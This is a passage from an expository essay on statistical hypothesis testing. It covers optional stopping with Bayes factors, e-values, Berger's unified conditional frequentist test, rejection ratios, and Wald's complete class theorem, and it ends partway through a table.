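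The bound can be exact. In an example from Sanborn and Hills, a coin lands heads either 75% of the time (H1) or 25% of the time (H0). Each head multiplies BF10 by 3 and each tail divides it by 3, so BF10 reaches 27 when heads lead tails by three. If H0 is true, the chance that heads ever lead by three is exactly 1/27.

With normal data and the normal prior used earlier, whose standard deviation is σ, BF10 reaches 20 at a z of 3.04 after ten measurements, 3.27 after 100 and 3.90 after 10,000. This threshold rises faster than the peaks of z, so most experiments on a true H0 never reach it. The significance test's threshold stays at 1.96, which z is certain to cross eventually even when H0 is true. Edwards, Lindman and Savage considered a researcher who plans to collect data until the posterior probability of a true hypothesis falls to 0.01. They concluded that 99 times out of 100 this will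 never happen, "no matter how many data you, or your children after you, may collect".

### E-values

Statisticians now treat this bound as part of a wider theory. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that H0 allows, so large values count against H0. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows in one line that a likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses is an e-value. Write p0 and p1 for the densities of the data under H0 and H1. Then

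expected value of p1/p0 under H0 = ∫ p0 × (p1/p0) = ∫ p1 = 1

Averaging over a proper prior fixed in advance turns H1 into a single density p1, so the Bayes factor against a point null is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when H0 is true. Such a quantity is 20 or more in at most 5% of cases. More generally, rejecting H0 when the e-value is at least 1/α gives a Type I error rate of at most α.

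E-values from successive studies can be multiplied. If one study gives 5 and the next gives 4, the product is 20, which is enough to reject H0 at the 5% level. The 5% bound on the type I error rate still holds if the researcher ran the second study only because the first looked promising, since under H0 the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the first one was. Grünwald calls this optional continuation.

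The drawback of e-values is their demanding threshold. In Berger's example, z = 2.3 gave a p-value of 0.021 and a BF10 of 2.6. Used as an e-value, that BF10 allows rejection of H0 only at a level of about 0.4. E-values are also useful when the consequences of errors become known only after the data are in, a point that belongs to the decision theorists' case.

### Where the bound fails

Lopes and Polson quote Bill Jefferys's remark that frequentists can keep sampling until they get the conclusion they want, whereas Bayesians cannot. That is true of Bayesian tests that meet the conditions of the proof, but many Bayesian methods don't.

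**Alternatives fitted to the data.** If the researcher sets H1 equal to the observed sample mean, BF10 is exp(z²/2), which reaches 100 when z reaches 3.03. Even when H0 is true, z eventually crosses any fixed threshold, so a researcher who keeps sampling is certain to get a Bayes factor as large as they like. Mayo argues that ignoring the sampling plan always allows a researcher to find strong Bayes factor evidence against a true H0. That is true of this Bayes factor, but not of one whose prior was proper and fixed in advance. Step 1 of the proof fails here because H1 is no longer a single distribution, and the average of exp(z²/2) under H0 is infinite even at a fixed sample size.

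The best-known example, which Peter Armitage gave in 1962, uses a flat prior over all values of θ. With this prior, the 95% credible interval is identical to the 95% confidence interval, so it excludes zero whenever |z| is above 1.96. A researcher who samples until |z| passes 1.96 will always get an interval that excludes zero. If θ is zero, that interval misses it, yet the researcher reports a 95% probability that the interval contains θ.

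Using a proper prior solves only part of the problem. With the normal prior of standard deviation σ, the interval still excludes zero eventually. But this prior gives no probability to θ being exactly zero, and the interval's coverage, averaged over the prior, stays at 95% under any stopping rule, which isn't guaranteed with a flat prior.

Jerome Cornfield answered in 1966 that anyone who worries about rejecting a true H0 must think it could be true, and should therefore give it some prior probability, as Jeffreys did. The problem then becomes a test of a point null, to which the 1/k bound applies. Mayo replies that the worry is about the Type I error rate and does not depend on thinking H0 probable. That is a fair statement of the frequentist position, but giving H0 some prior probability does limit the Type I error rate, provided the prior on the parameter under H1 is also proper.

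Some default priors change as the experiment grows. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) describe a researcher who gives pots of wheat different doses of fertiliser and tests whether growth depends on dose, using a popular default prior for regression. The prior's width depends on the doses and the number of pots. The researcher planned 40 pots but looks at the results after 23, and the priors for 23 and 40 pots give different Bayes factors. If the researcher always uses the prior for the current number of pots, H1 changes while the data come in and the proof no longer applies. Using the prior for all 40 pots keeps H1 fixed, but the prior would have to change if more pots became available later.

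Suppose the coin in Sanborn and Hills's example is fair, so that both hypotheses, 75% heads and 25% heads, are false. The lead of heads over tails then has no tendency to drift in either direction, and it eventually reaches every whole number, positive and negative. A lead of 13 for either side gives odds of more than a million to one, so a researcher who can keep flipping indefinitely can get such odds for whichever hypothesis they prefer.

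### Nulls with free parameters

Most real null hypotheses leave some quantity unspecified, such as the shared success rate when two treatments are hypothesized to be equally successful, or, usually, the standard deviation when a mean is hypothesized to be zero. A Bayesian averages over the unknown quantity with a prior, under H0 as well as H1. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, show that the 1/k bound then holds only on average over H0's prior, a guarantee they call semi-frequentist.

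A test can keep its average Type I error rate at 5% and still reject H0 every time a particular success rate is the true one, if that rate has 1% of H0's prior probability. A commonly recommended default Bayes factor for comparing two proportions does not keep its Type I error rate within the bound at every success rate.

Hendriksen and colleagues also prove that there are important exceptions, of which Jeffreys's t-test is the most useful. It tests whether the mean μ of normal data is zero when the standard deviation σ is unknown. The prior on σ is proportional to 1/σ under both hypotheses, and H1 adds a proper prior on the effect size, μ/σ. Changing the units from metres to centimetres multiplies every measurement by 100 but leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. When H0 is true, the Bayes factor therefore has the same distribution whatever σ is, so a guarantee that holds on average holds for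 every σ.

This result is surprising after Armitage's example because the prior on σ is improper. It holds because σ plays the same role in both hypotheses. Hendriksen and colleagues extend the proof to other models with a similar symmetry, such as those where adding a constant to every measurement makes no difference, provided the prior is the one that matches the symmetry (the right Haar prior).

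The stopping rule must also respect the symmetry. Stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20 meets this requirement, but stopping when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20 does not, because whether the sum reaches 20 depends on the units.

For nulls without this symmetry, Grünwald and others have found a way to choose a prior for H0, based on the prior for H1, that makes the Bayes factor an e-value for every distribution in H0. The guarantee covers optional continuation, which is weaker than a guarantee that covers stopping at any moment. The priors this method produces can differ greatly from the usual defaults. Grünwald also acknowledges that nobody has yet developed an e-value for an enormous range of problems that have established p-values.

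### Rouder's simulations and their critics

Psychologists debated optional stopping in the 2010s, after simulations by Yu and colleagues and by Sanborn and Hills showed that it changes how often Bayes factors reach particular values. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, replied that both groups had judged Bayesian statistics as if they were frequentist ones. He proposed a different test: if the posterior odds are 3.5 to 1 for H0, then among all experiments that produce those odds, H0 should be true 3.5 times as often as H1.

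One simulation ran 20,000 experiments in which the effect was zero and 20,000 in which it was 0.4 standard deviations, with ten observations in each. The odds were about 3.5 to 1 for H0 in 3,072 of the experiments with no effect and 858 of those with an effect, a ratio of 3.6, which is close to the reported odds. In a second version, each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. About 58% of experiments reached 10 to 1, and the distribution of the odds looked quite different, with clumps at the two stopping points, but the reported odds still matched the observed ratios.

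The match also held when he drew the real effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and used that distribution as the prior. It held even when the simulated researchers stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05, although their significance tests then rejected 11.5% of true nulls.

Rouder's result is a theorem. Every data set with a Bayes factor of 10 is ten times as probable under H1 as under H0, so all such data sets taken together are also ten times as probable under H1, whatever the stopping rule. Rouder's phrase "unaffected by stopping" therefore means that the reported odds are correct on average if the real effects follow the prior.

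De Heide and Grünwald accept the theorem but question its relevance, because few researchers believe their priors in that sense. The standard Cauchy prior gives a probability of more than 1 in 20 to an effect above six standard deviations. If the standard deviation is one metre, as in one of their examples, a new fertiliser has that chance of making corn grow more than six metres taller on average. They also asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys's prior for a coin whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under this prior, and most refused. The bet wins 11 cents if the probability of heads is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and loses a dollar if it is within 0.01 of one half.

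De Heide and Grünwald repeated Rouder's experiment using the Bayesian t-test with its Cauchy prior, but fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations. With ten observations, the reported odds were somewhat wrong. When sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25, the reported odds were badly wrong, and experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence for H1. Other fixed effects gave similar results. De Heide and Grünwald want the odds to be roughly right for any plausible effect, not only on average over a prior that nobody fully believes.

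The table uses the simpler normal model to show where the error comes from. It compares how often a BF10 of exactly 10, computed with the normal prior of standard deviation σ, occurs when the effect is 0.3σ and when it is zero.

| Observations | Sample mean needed for BF10 = 10 | Actual ratio, effect of 0.3σ against none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24σ | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.88σ | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.57σ | 12 |

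After five observations, the Bayes factor reaches 10 only if the sample mean is at least 1.24σ from zero. Under the prior, real effects of that size are common. If the real effect is 0.3σ, a mean that large is a fluke, and it occurs nearly as often when there is no effect.

A researcher who had planned exactly five observations would overstate the evidence by just as much, so the stopping rule did not create this error. But stopping at 10 to 1 selects experiments with early flukes, where a wrong prior causes the largest errors. Rouder's conclusion holds for someone who would bet on the prior, but this selection makes de Heide and Grünwald's objection more important for the default priors that most psychologists use.

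Frequentists can also use the same procedure and ignore its Bayesian interpretation. De Heide and Grünwald report Schönbrodt and colleagues' simulation study of the Bayesian t-test with optional stopping. A researcher who takes at least 20 observations and then stops once the Bayes factor reaches 7 in favor of either hypothesis will miss fewer than 4% of effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more. The average sample is considerably smaller than an ordinary t-test with the same error rates would need.

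### Is a limit of 1/k enough?

Mayo argues that a limit on the error rate is not enough to control it, because error probabilities must be "controlled at small values". For a BF10 of 3, which Bayesians commonly label moderate evidence, the limit is one third. When H0 is true and 100 measurements are planned in advance, the Bayes factor exceeds 3 in 0.9% of experiments. If the researcher looks after every measurement and can continue indefinitely, the rate could be as high as 33%. The stopping rule therefore affects the reliability of the procedure, even though it doesn't affect the Bayes factor.

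Bayesians see nothing wrong with that 33%. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments, half with no effect and half with real effects drawn from the prior, and stop each one only when BF10 reaches 3. Nearly all of the 500 experiments with real effects eventually reach 3, and so do up to 167 of the 500 without. Among the experiments that stop, real effects therefore outnumber true nulls by about 3 to 1, as a Bayes factor of 3 implies. A reader can use the Bayes factor to judge how far to trust the result, but not how easily the researcher could have got it without any effect.

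A Bayesian who also wants a low Type I error rate can choose a higher threshold. For a point null with no free parameters, stopping only when BF10 reaches 20 keeps the rate at or below 5%, and a threshold of 100 keeps it at or below 1%, so Mayo's demand for a low error rate is easy to meet. A higher threshold means a longer experiment or more missed effects.

A higher threshold for BF10 doesn't constrain a researcher who hopes to find no effect. A company that wants to show its product has no side effects could stop as soon as BF01 passes 3. If the true effect is 0.1σ, the chance that BF01 passes 3 at some point is at least 71%, since that is the chance that it is above 3 at the hundredth measurement alone. The 1/k bound doesn't prevent this, because for BF01 it holds only on average over H1's prior.

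## Can one test satisfy both Bayesians and frequentists?

Fisher and Jeffreys objected that a fixed-level test gives the same error rate for a result on the cut-off as for one far beyond it. A posterior probability changes with the data, but frequentists distrust it because it needs a prior. In the 1970s Jack Kiefer and Lawrence Brown looked for an error rate that would change with the data and keep its long-run guarantee. They computed it only over data sets about as informative as the one observed. In the same way, a frequentist in the example with two observations can report 100% or 50% confidence, depending on the data, instead of 75% every time.

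Kiefer and Brown had no good rule for deciding which data sets to group as equally informative, and different groupings give different error rates. Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994) proved in *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test* that one grouping makes the frequentist's conditional error rate equal to the Bayesian's posterior probability. Their proof covers tests between two simple hypotheses, meaning that each one specifies the exact distribution of the data.

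### How the conditional test works

Berger's 2003 version of the test uses two p-values. The ordinary one, p0, is the probability under H0 of a result at least as favourable to H1 as the one observed. The other, p1, is the probability under H1 of a result at least as favourable to H0 as the one observed.

1. Reject H0 if p0 is no larger than p1, and accept H0 otherwise.
2. Call the larger of the two p-values S, and treat all results with the same S as equally strong.
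3. After rejecting H0, report how often results with this S would lead to rejection if H0 were true. After accepting H0, report how often they would lead to acceptance if H1 were true.

The researcher uses the p-values only to rank the data and does not report them.

Suppose we take one measurement, x = 1, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is −1 under H0 and 1 under H1. The measurement is two standard deviations above H0's mean, so p0 is 0.023, and it equals H1's mean, so p1 is 0.5. S is therefore 0.5. The only other result with this S is x = −1, where the two p-values trade places. Under H0 the density is 0.054 at x = 1 and 0.399 at x = −1. If H0 is true and the result is one of these two, the probability that x = 1 is 0.054/(0.054 + 0.399) = 11.9%, which is the conditional Type I error rate.

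The Bayesian calculation uses different densities. At x = 1 the density is 0.054 under H0 and 0.399 under H1, so BF01 is 0.135. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of H0 is 0.135/1.135, which is also 11.9%.

| x | p-value | Ordinary Type I error rate | BF01 | Conditional error rate and posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.136 | 0.159 | 0.82 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.135 | 0.119 |
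| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.159 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The test rejects H0 whenever x is above zero, so its ordinary Type I error rate is 0.159 in every row. The conditional rates also average 0.159 over all the data H0 would produce, so a frequentist who reports them keeps the long-run guarantee.

### Why the two numbers are equal

The agreement also holds without the symmetry of this example. Suppose the observed BF01 is b and the test rejects H0. For continuous data, consider all results whose S lies in a tiny range of width w around the observed value.

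1. A p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the hypothesis it tests is true. For results that lead to rejection, S is p1, so under H1 the rejecting results in this range have probability w.
2. For results that lead to acceptance, S is p0, so under H0 the accepting results in this range also have probability w.
3. Each rejecting result in the range is b times as probable under H0 as under H1. Under H0 the rejecting results therefore have probability b × w.
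4. If H0 is true, the share of these results that lead to rejection is bw/(bw + w) = b/(1 + b).

With even prior odds, b/(1 + b) is the posterior probability of H0. The same argument with the hypotheses swapped gives a conditional Type II error rate of 1/(1 + b) when the test accepts H0.

The reported error rate depends only on b, so the stopping rule does not affect it. A different rule changes which results the test groups together but leaves their relative frequency at b to 1. In an example adapted from Wolpert's *Testing Simple Hypotheses*, a study tests a mean of 0 against a mean of 1 and ends after 20 measurements with a sample mean of 0.7. A reader can calculate an error rate of 0.018 without knowing why the researchers stopped. Berger concedes that the stopping rule can move the boundary between rejection and acceptance, but any result near the boundary has a large reported error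 rate.

The test's rejection region is the one that makes the ordinary Type I and Type II error rates equal, so researchers do not choose α. Those who prefer to set α themselves can keep a 5% cut-off, add a matching region for accepting H0 and make no decision in between. In the example, they would reject H0 above 0.645, accept it below −0.645 and make no decision in 31% of experiments, whichever hypothesis is true. A result exactly on the 5% cut-off has a conditional error rate of 0.22.

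Jeffreys might have had a small complaint about the rejection region, because when the two hypotheses are not mirror images, the test can reject H0 although the Bayes factor slightly favours it. In one of Berger's examples, the test rejects H0 for values of BF01 up to 1.24, where the reported error rate is 0.55. Berger thinks this matters little, since nobody would rely on a rejection with that error rate.

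### Alternatives that cover many values

Most tests compare θ = 0 with θ ≠ 0, so H1 does not give a single distribution for the data. Berger, Boukai and Wang (1997), in *Unified Frequentist and Bayesian Testing of a Precise Hypothesis*, extended the method to this case by averaging over a prior, which turns H1 into one distribution. Since H0 is a single point, the conditional Type I error rate is still a real error rate, and it still equals the posterior probability of H0. For z = 2.3 and the Cauchy prior, a conditional frequentist would report an error rate of 0.28, where Fisher would report a p-value of 0.021.

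The Type II error rate depends on the true value of θ, and only its average over the posterior distribution of θ equals the posterior probability of H1. In *Unified Bayesian and conditional frequentist testing procedures*, Dass reduces many null hypotheses with free parameters to simple hypotheses, using the kind of symmetry that makes Jeffreys's t-test safe under optional stopping.

The conditional Type I error rate depends on the prior even though it assumes H0 is true, because the prior affects p1 and therefore which results that lead to accepting H0 count as equal in strength to the observed one. For 100 measurements and z = 1.96, the test rejects H0 under normal priors with standard deviations of 0.17σ, 0.5σ and σ, but it reports error rates of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.60 respectively. Each rate is a correct frequency for a different group of data sets. A frequentist who adopts the test therefore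 has to decide how wide the prior should be, which is the hardest question for users of Bayes factors.

### Objections to the unified test

In a comment published in the same issue as Berger's 2003 paper, Mayo argued that the unified test keeps the phrase "error probability" but changes its meaning. Neyman and Pearson wanted to keep the rate of wrong rejections small, whatever the prior probabilities. Berger's version of the frequentist principle requires only that reported error rates be accurate on average, so a test can satisfy it while rejecting H0 with a reported error rate of 45%.

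Berger replied that the conditional rates come from the sampling distribution alone, and that the paper could leave out Bayesian analysis without changing them. This is true when both hypotheses are simple. A researcher who wants a low ordinary Type I error rate can use the version of the test with a no-decision region. Berger's reply is less convincing when H1 is composite, because the grouping of the data then depends on a prior.

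Mayo also warned against dismissing results with p-values near 0.05. If the conditional error rate for rejecting H0 is 0.2, someone who treats the result as little evidence against H0 will be wrong in 80% of such cases. This is a good reason not to accept H0 just because a conditional error rate looks high, but it is no objection to reporting the 0.2, since readers can work out the 80% from it.

Subhash Lele asked how to choose among the many possible ways to group the data. Berger answered that only this grouping achieves the unification, and that others can give absurd results. In one example, grouping by the smaller of the two p-values produces an error rate that never falls below one third after a rejection, however strong the evidence. But Berger judges a grouping by whether its error rates follow the Bayes factor, so this argument will not persuade someone who doubts Bayes factors.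 Nancy Reid thought the supposed agreement between Fisher and Jeffreys was essentially "to have Fisher acknowledge Jeffreys was correct".

Michael Lavine showed that the test can contradict itself when hypotheses overlap. A client wanted to compare three hypotheses about how a plant inherits its traits, one tetrasomic and two disomic. Suppose the data are ten times as probable under the first disomic form as under the tetrasomic hypothesis, and almost impossible under the second disomic form. The Bayes factor for the first form against the tetrasomic hypothesis is 10, but for disomic inheritance of either form, with equal weight on each, it is only 5. The broader claim must be true if the narrower one is, yet it appears to have less support.

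A Bayesian who assigns fixed prior probabilities to all three hypotheses avoids the contradiction, because the broader claim can never have a lower posterior probability than the narrower one. Conditional frequentists may have no such remedy. Berger concedes that the unification seems to work well only when the two hypotheses being tested have equal prior probabilities, and that nobody has managed to extend it to several hypotheses at once. When Wesley Johnson asked about a regression with 20 possible explanatory variables, Berger answered that the method cannot handle it.

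The test also assumes that one of its two hypotheses is true. Ronald Christensen objected that the test has little to do with Fisher's idea of testing, in which a researcher checks a model without an alternative. For that case, Berger suggested inventing a broad alternative or using the bound −e p ln p to set a lower limit on the error rate.

### Rejection ratios

In *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin, Berger and Sellke suggest a simpler way to connect the two approaches. Before the experiment, the researcher divides power by α. This pre-experimental rejection ratio is how many times as often the test rejects H0 when H1 is true as when H0 is true. The usual targets of 80% power and α = 0.05 give a ratio of 16. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds of H1 to H0 gives the odds that a rejection will be correct.

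In a psychology experiment that Benjamin had run with two other colleagues, 71 Asian-American students chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. Some had first answered questions about their family background. Based on the typical effect in similar research, the experiment had a power of 0.19, so its rejection ratio was only 3.8.

Geneticists have used the same calculation to set α. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which was searching for links between genes and diseases, put the prior odds of a real link at 1 to 100,000. It assumed a power of 0.5 and wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported link was real, which required an α of 5 in 10 million.

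The paper recommends replacing the rejection ratio with the Bayes factor after the experiment. A trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand recorded 74 infections among 8,198 people given a placebo and 51 among 8,197 given the vaccine. The one-sided p-value was 0.02. Power was 0.45 at α = 0.05, so the rejection ratio was 0.45/0.05 = 9. The Bayes factor was 4.0 with the study team's prior, and no prior could have raised it above 8.35. The ratio of 9 therefore overstated the evidence from this result.

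The two quantities are connected by a short calculation. Suppose H0 is a point null and is true, and consider only the experiments in which the test rejects it. Within this group, each data set has probability P(data | H0)/α. The average Bayes factor is therefore

average BF10 = Σ [P(data | H0)/α] × [P(data | H1)/P(data | H0)] = (1/α) × Σ P(data | H1) = power/α

The sums are over all data sets that lead to rejection, and the power is an average over H1's prior. The authors conclude that the Bayes factor is as legitimate a frequentist report as the rejection ratio, and better because it depends on the data.

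The calculation is correct, but the guarantee is weak. In the example with means of −1 and 1, power is 0.841 and α is 0.159, so BF10 averages 5.3 over the wrong rejections. Half of those BF10 values are below 2.3, and a few very large ones pull the average up. The result also does not limit the number of wrong rejections. Many other reports have the same average, including a constant 5.3, as the authors acknowledge. Similarly, BF01 averages α/power over correct rejections, but only if the real effects follow the prior, so the authors do not call this result strictly frequentist.

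### Does high power make a rejection more convincing?

Mayo (2016), in *When the rejection ratio (1 – β)/α turns evidence on its head*, objects to treating power divided by α as a measure of evidence at all. A one-sided test that rejects H0 when the estimate is more than two standard errors above zero has an α of 0.023. The table compares several alternatives when the estimate is right at that cut-off, with effects measured in standard errors.

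| Effect under H1 | Power | Power divided by α | BF10 for a result on the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 37 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 43 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 44 | 0.08 |

The rejection ratio rises with the size of the effect, while the evidence for that effect falls. If the true effect were five standard errors, an estimate of two standard errors would be very surprising. Mayo cites Stephen Senn's point that researchers set high power to detect an effect they would not like to miss, which is different from the effect they can infer from a significant result.

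Berger, Bayarri and colleagues (2016), in *The Use of Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios in Testing Hypotheses*, credit Mayo with this point and use it to argue for the Bayes factor, which moves in the right direction. Mayo, however, complains in *Fallacies of Rejection, Nouvelle Cuisine, and assorted New Monsters* (2016), a post on the *Error Statistics* blog, that critics use power and α for a purpose they serve badly, then cite the failure as a reason to replace them with a Bayes factor.

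Both are right about the ratio, which describes a planned experiment and should not be used to interpret a particular result. In the genetics example, all 21 links that the consortium reported had passed a test designed to give odds of 10 to 1, but their posterior odds ranged from 10⁶⁸ to 1 in favour of a link to 10 to 1 against. By 2016, other studies had replicated every link except the one with odds of 10 to 1 against it.

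### The most powerful test on average

Frequentists also have a reason to use Bayes factors that does not depend on interpreting them as evidence. When both hypotheses are simple, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio of H1 to H0. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, shows that among all tests of two such hypotheses with the same α, the most powerful rejects H0 when this ratio is above some cut-off. Adding a data set to the rejection region increases α by the data set's probability under H0 and power by its probability under H1. The ratio is therefore the power gained per unit of α, so the most powerful test adds the data sets with the highest ratios first, until it reaches the chosen α.

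Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, applies this to alternatives that cover many values. Averaging over the prior turns H1 into a single distribution, so the likelihood ratio becomes the Bayes factor and power becomes power averaged over the prior. At a fixed α, no test statistic has greater average power than the Bayes factor. For a point null, α is the ordinary Type I error rate and does not depend on the prior. A frequentist can treat the prior as a set of weights showing where power matters most.

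Suppose a researcher with 100 measurements expects a positive effect and uses a normal prior centred on 0.2σ with a standard deviation of 0.1σ. The Bayes factor test with α = 0.05 rejects H0 when z is above 1.645 or below about −5.6. Its power, averaged over the prior, is 0.60, compared with 0.51 for the usual two-sided test. But if the true effect is −0.2σ, its power is 0.0003, compared with 0.52 for the two-sided test. Both tests have a Type I error rate of 5%, so a bad prior reduces power without causing extra wrong rejections.

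In the simplest problems, the lemma leads to the ordinary test. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the Bayes factor for a normal mean rises with |z|, so the best 5% test is the ordinary two-sided z-test. For a one-sided test of a normal mean, the Bayes factor rises with z whatever the prior, so the ordinary one-sided test is best for every possible effect. Fowlie shows more generally that if the Bayes factor rises with the same summary of the data whichever prior the researcher chooses for H1, one test has the greatest power against every alternative.

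When H0 has free parameters, the lemma controls only the average Type I error rate over H0's prior. A researcher can control the maximum rate instead by putting all of H0's prior probability on the parameter value where the error rate is highest. Fowlie warns that the resulting Bayes factor will tend to overstate the evidence against H0.

The lemma gives Bayesians some reassurance too, because a rule such as "reject H0 when BF10 is above 3" has at least as much average power as any other test with the same Type I error rate. A Bayesian would still judge the Bayes factor by its size, while a frequentist would ask how often one at least as large would occur if H0 were true. The lemma also takes α as given, so it cannot settle whether 5% is a sensible choice in large samples, where the most powerful 5% test can reject H0 even when the Bayes factor favours H0. The answer depends on how serious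 each kind of error would be.

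## What follows if tests are judged by the consequences of acting on them?

Decision theorists use the harm each kind of mistake would do to work out how strong the evidence must be to reject H0. Abraham Wald began this approach in 1939.

### Loss, risk and admissibility

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, set out the standard definitions. A decision problem consists of the possible truths, the available actions, a model that gives the probability of the data under each truth, and a loss function that gives a number for how bad each action is under each truth. In the simplest test, the actions are to reject or accept H0, and a correct action has zero loss. The loss function then has only two nonzero values, one for a false rejection and one for a false acceptance.

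Risk is the loss averaged over the data that a given truth would produce. It is a frequentist quantity, because the truth stays fixed while the data vary, and it needs no prior. If H0 is true, the risk of a test is α times the loss from a false rejection. If H1 is true, it is β times the loss from a false acceptance.

One procedure dominates another if its risk is never higher, whatever the truth, and is lower for at least one possible truth. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. Suppose a researcher has ten measurements but runs the two-sided 5% test on only the first five. Against a true effect of 0.5σ, this test has a power of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for the same test on all ten. The full test has the same α and more power against every effect, so it dominates the test on five measurements and makes it inadmissible.

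In most comparisons, neither test dominates the other. For example, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the risk if H0 is true and increases it if H1 is true. To choose between the two tests, a researcher has to weigh one risk against the other.

### How large must the Bayes factor be?

After seeing the data, a Bayesian can compare the two actions directly. Rejecting H0 is a mistake only if H0 is true, so its expected loss is the cost of a false rejection times the posterior probability of H0. The expected loss of accepting H0 is the cost of a false acceptance times the posterior probability of H1. The Bayesian rejects H0 if the first number is smaller. Since the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds, this means

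reject H0 when BF10 > (cost of false rejection / cost of false acceptance) × prior odds of H0 against H1

Suppose the result in Berger's example, z = 2.3 with a BF10 of about 2.6, comes from an early trial of a blood pressure drug. The company will lose $20 million if it develops a useless drug and $10 million in profit if it abandons a useful one. With even prior odds, it should go ahead if BF10 is above 2, as it is here. Its expected loss is 0.28 × 20 = $5.6 million if it goes ahead and 0.72 × 10 = $7.2 million if it stops. But if only a third of such drugs work, the prior odds are 2 to 1 in favour of H0, BF10 must be above 4, and the company should stop. A z of 2.9, with a BF10 of 8.1, would justify going ahead in both cases.

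Using a conventional threshold therefore implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who starts from even odds and rejects H0 only when BF10 is above 3 is acting as if a false rejection were three times as bad as a false acceptance. Senn's advice to choose the more probable hypothesis is right if the two mistakes are equally bad.

According to Robert and colleagues, this approach is appealing because a prior, a model, a loss function and the data together determine a single decision, whereas followers of Fisher or Neyman have to choose a procedure and then study its properties.

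The formula assumes, often wrongly, that every false acceptance causes the same loss. Failing to develop a drug that lowers blood pressure by 20 points is worse than missing one that lowers it by a single point. If the loss depends on θ, the Bayesian averages it over the posterior distribution of θ under H1, and the Bayes factor alone no longer settles the decision. Under the normal prior with standard deviation σ, a z of 2.3 gives a posterior mean effect of about 0.66σ if it comes from ten measurements, but 0.023σ if it comes from 10,000. If the loss from missing an effect is proportional to the effect's size, the average loss is nearly 30 times smaller in the second case.

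### Wald's complete class theorem

A frequentist can reach the same rule without posterior probabilities by choosing the test that minimizes a × α + b × β, where the weights a and b express how much each error rate matters.

As in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the researcher adds data sets to the rejection region in order of their Bayes factors, highest BF10 first, but now stops when the next one would no longer lower the sum a × (Type I error rate) + b × (Type II error rate). Adding a data set raises this sum by a × P(data | H0) and lowers it by b × P(data | H1), so the best region contains the data sets with BF10 above a/b.

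If a is the prior probability of H0 times the cost of a false rejection, and b is the prior probability of H1 times the cost of a false acceptance, the expected cost of errors is aα + bβ, where α and β are the probabilities of false rejection and false acceptance. The Bayesian test minimizes this cost by rejecting H0 when the Bayes factor for H1 over H0 exceeds a/b. When H1 covers many values, β is an average over the prior on those values.

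Wald showed that admissible procedures are generally Bayes rules, meaning that they have the lowest possible expected loss under some prior. With two simple hypotheses, a graph shows why. Each possible test is a point, with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical one. A researcher can toss a coin to decide between two tests, so the points fill a region without dents or holes. The admissible tests lie on its lower left edge. At each point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without entering it, and the line's slope gives a ratio a/b for which that test is best. Every admissible test is therefore a Bayes rule.

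Duanmu and Roy describe when this result, the complete class theorem, extends to more complicated problems. If there are finitely many possible truths and all losses are finite, every admissible procedure is a Bayes rule. In that case, any Bayes rule whose prior gives every truth some probability is also admissible. If the parameter can take a continuous range of values, the theorem requires the range to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its endpoints) and the risks to vary continuously.

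A normal mean that could be any number does not meet these conditions. Under weaker conditions, admissible procedures are limits of Bayes rules. The sample mean is such a limit, since Bayesian estimates approach it as the prior gets wider. But some limits of Bayes rules are inadmissible. Charles Stein showed that the sample mean is inadmissible when a researcher estimates three or more normal means at once and adds up the squared errors.

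*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) removes the conditions by extending the number system to include infinitely small numbers. A procedure is then admissible exactly when it is optimal under some prior that gives every parameter value a positive probability, which may be infinitely small.

Wald's theorem is a strong answer to frequentists who ask Bayesians to justify their methods by long-run performance, because admissibility is a long-run standard whose definition does not mention a prior. Where the theorem's conditions hold, a frequentist who refuses every Bayes rule and every limit of Bayes rules uses a procedure that another one beats. The theorem does not, however, show that anyone should believe the prior that makes a procedure optimal.

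Wald's theorem does not show that admissible procedures are good. A test that always accepts H0 is admissible, because its risk is zero when H0 is true and any test that sometimes rejects has a higher risk there. It is the Bayes rule for someone who is certain of H0. A less extreme case is the Bayesian estimate of θ in the earlier coverage example, which is x/2 for a single observation x. This estimate is admissible under squared-error loss, but when θ is 4 its average squared error is 4.25, compared with 1 for x itself. A frequentist who wants good performance at every value of θ can therefore accept Wald's theorem and still object to a particular Bayesian method.

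### Why a fixed α is hard to defend

Suppose the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and we test a mean of 0 (H0) against a mean of 1 (H1). The most powerful 5% test rejects H0 when the sample mean is above 1.645/√n. The table gives BF10 for a result exactly on this cut-off. It also gives the error rates of a test that weights the two errors equally, which rejects H0 when the sample mean is above one half.

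| n | Cut-off of the 5% test | β of the 5% test | BF10 on the cut-off | α and β if the cut-off is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.16 |
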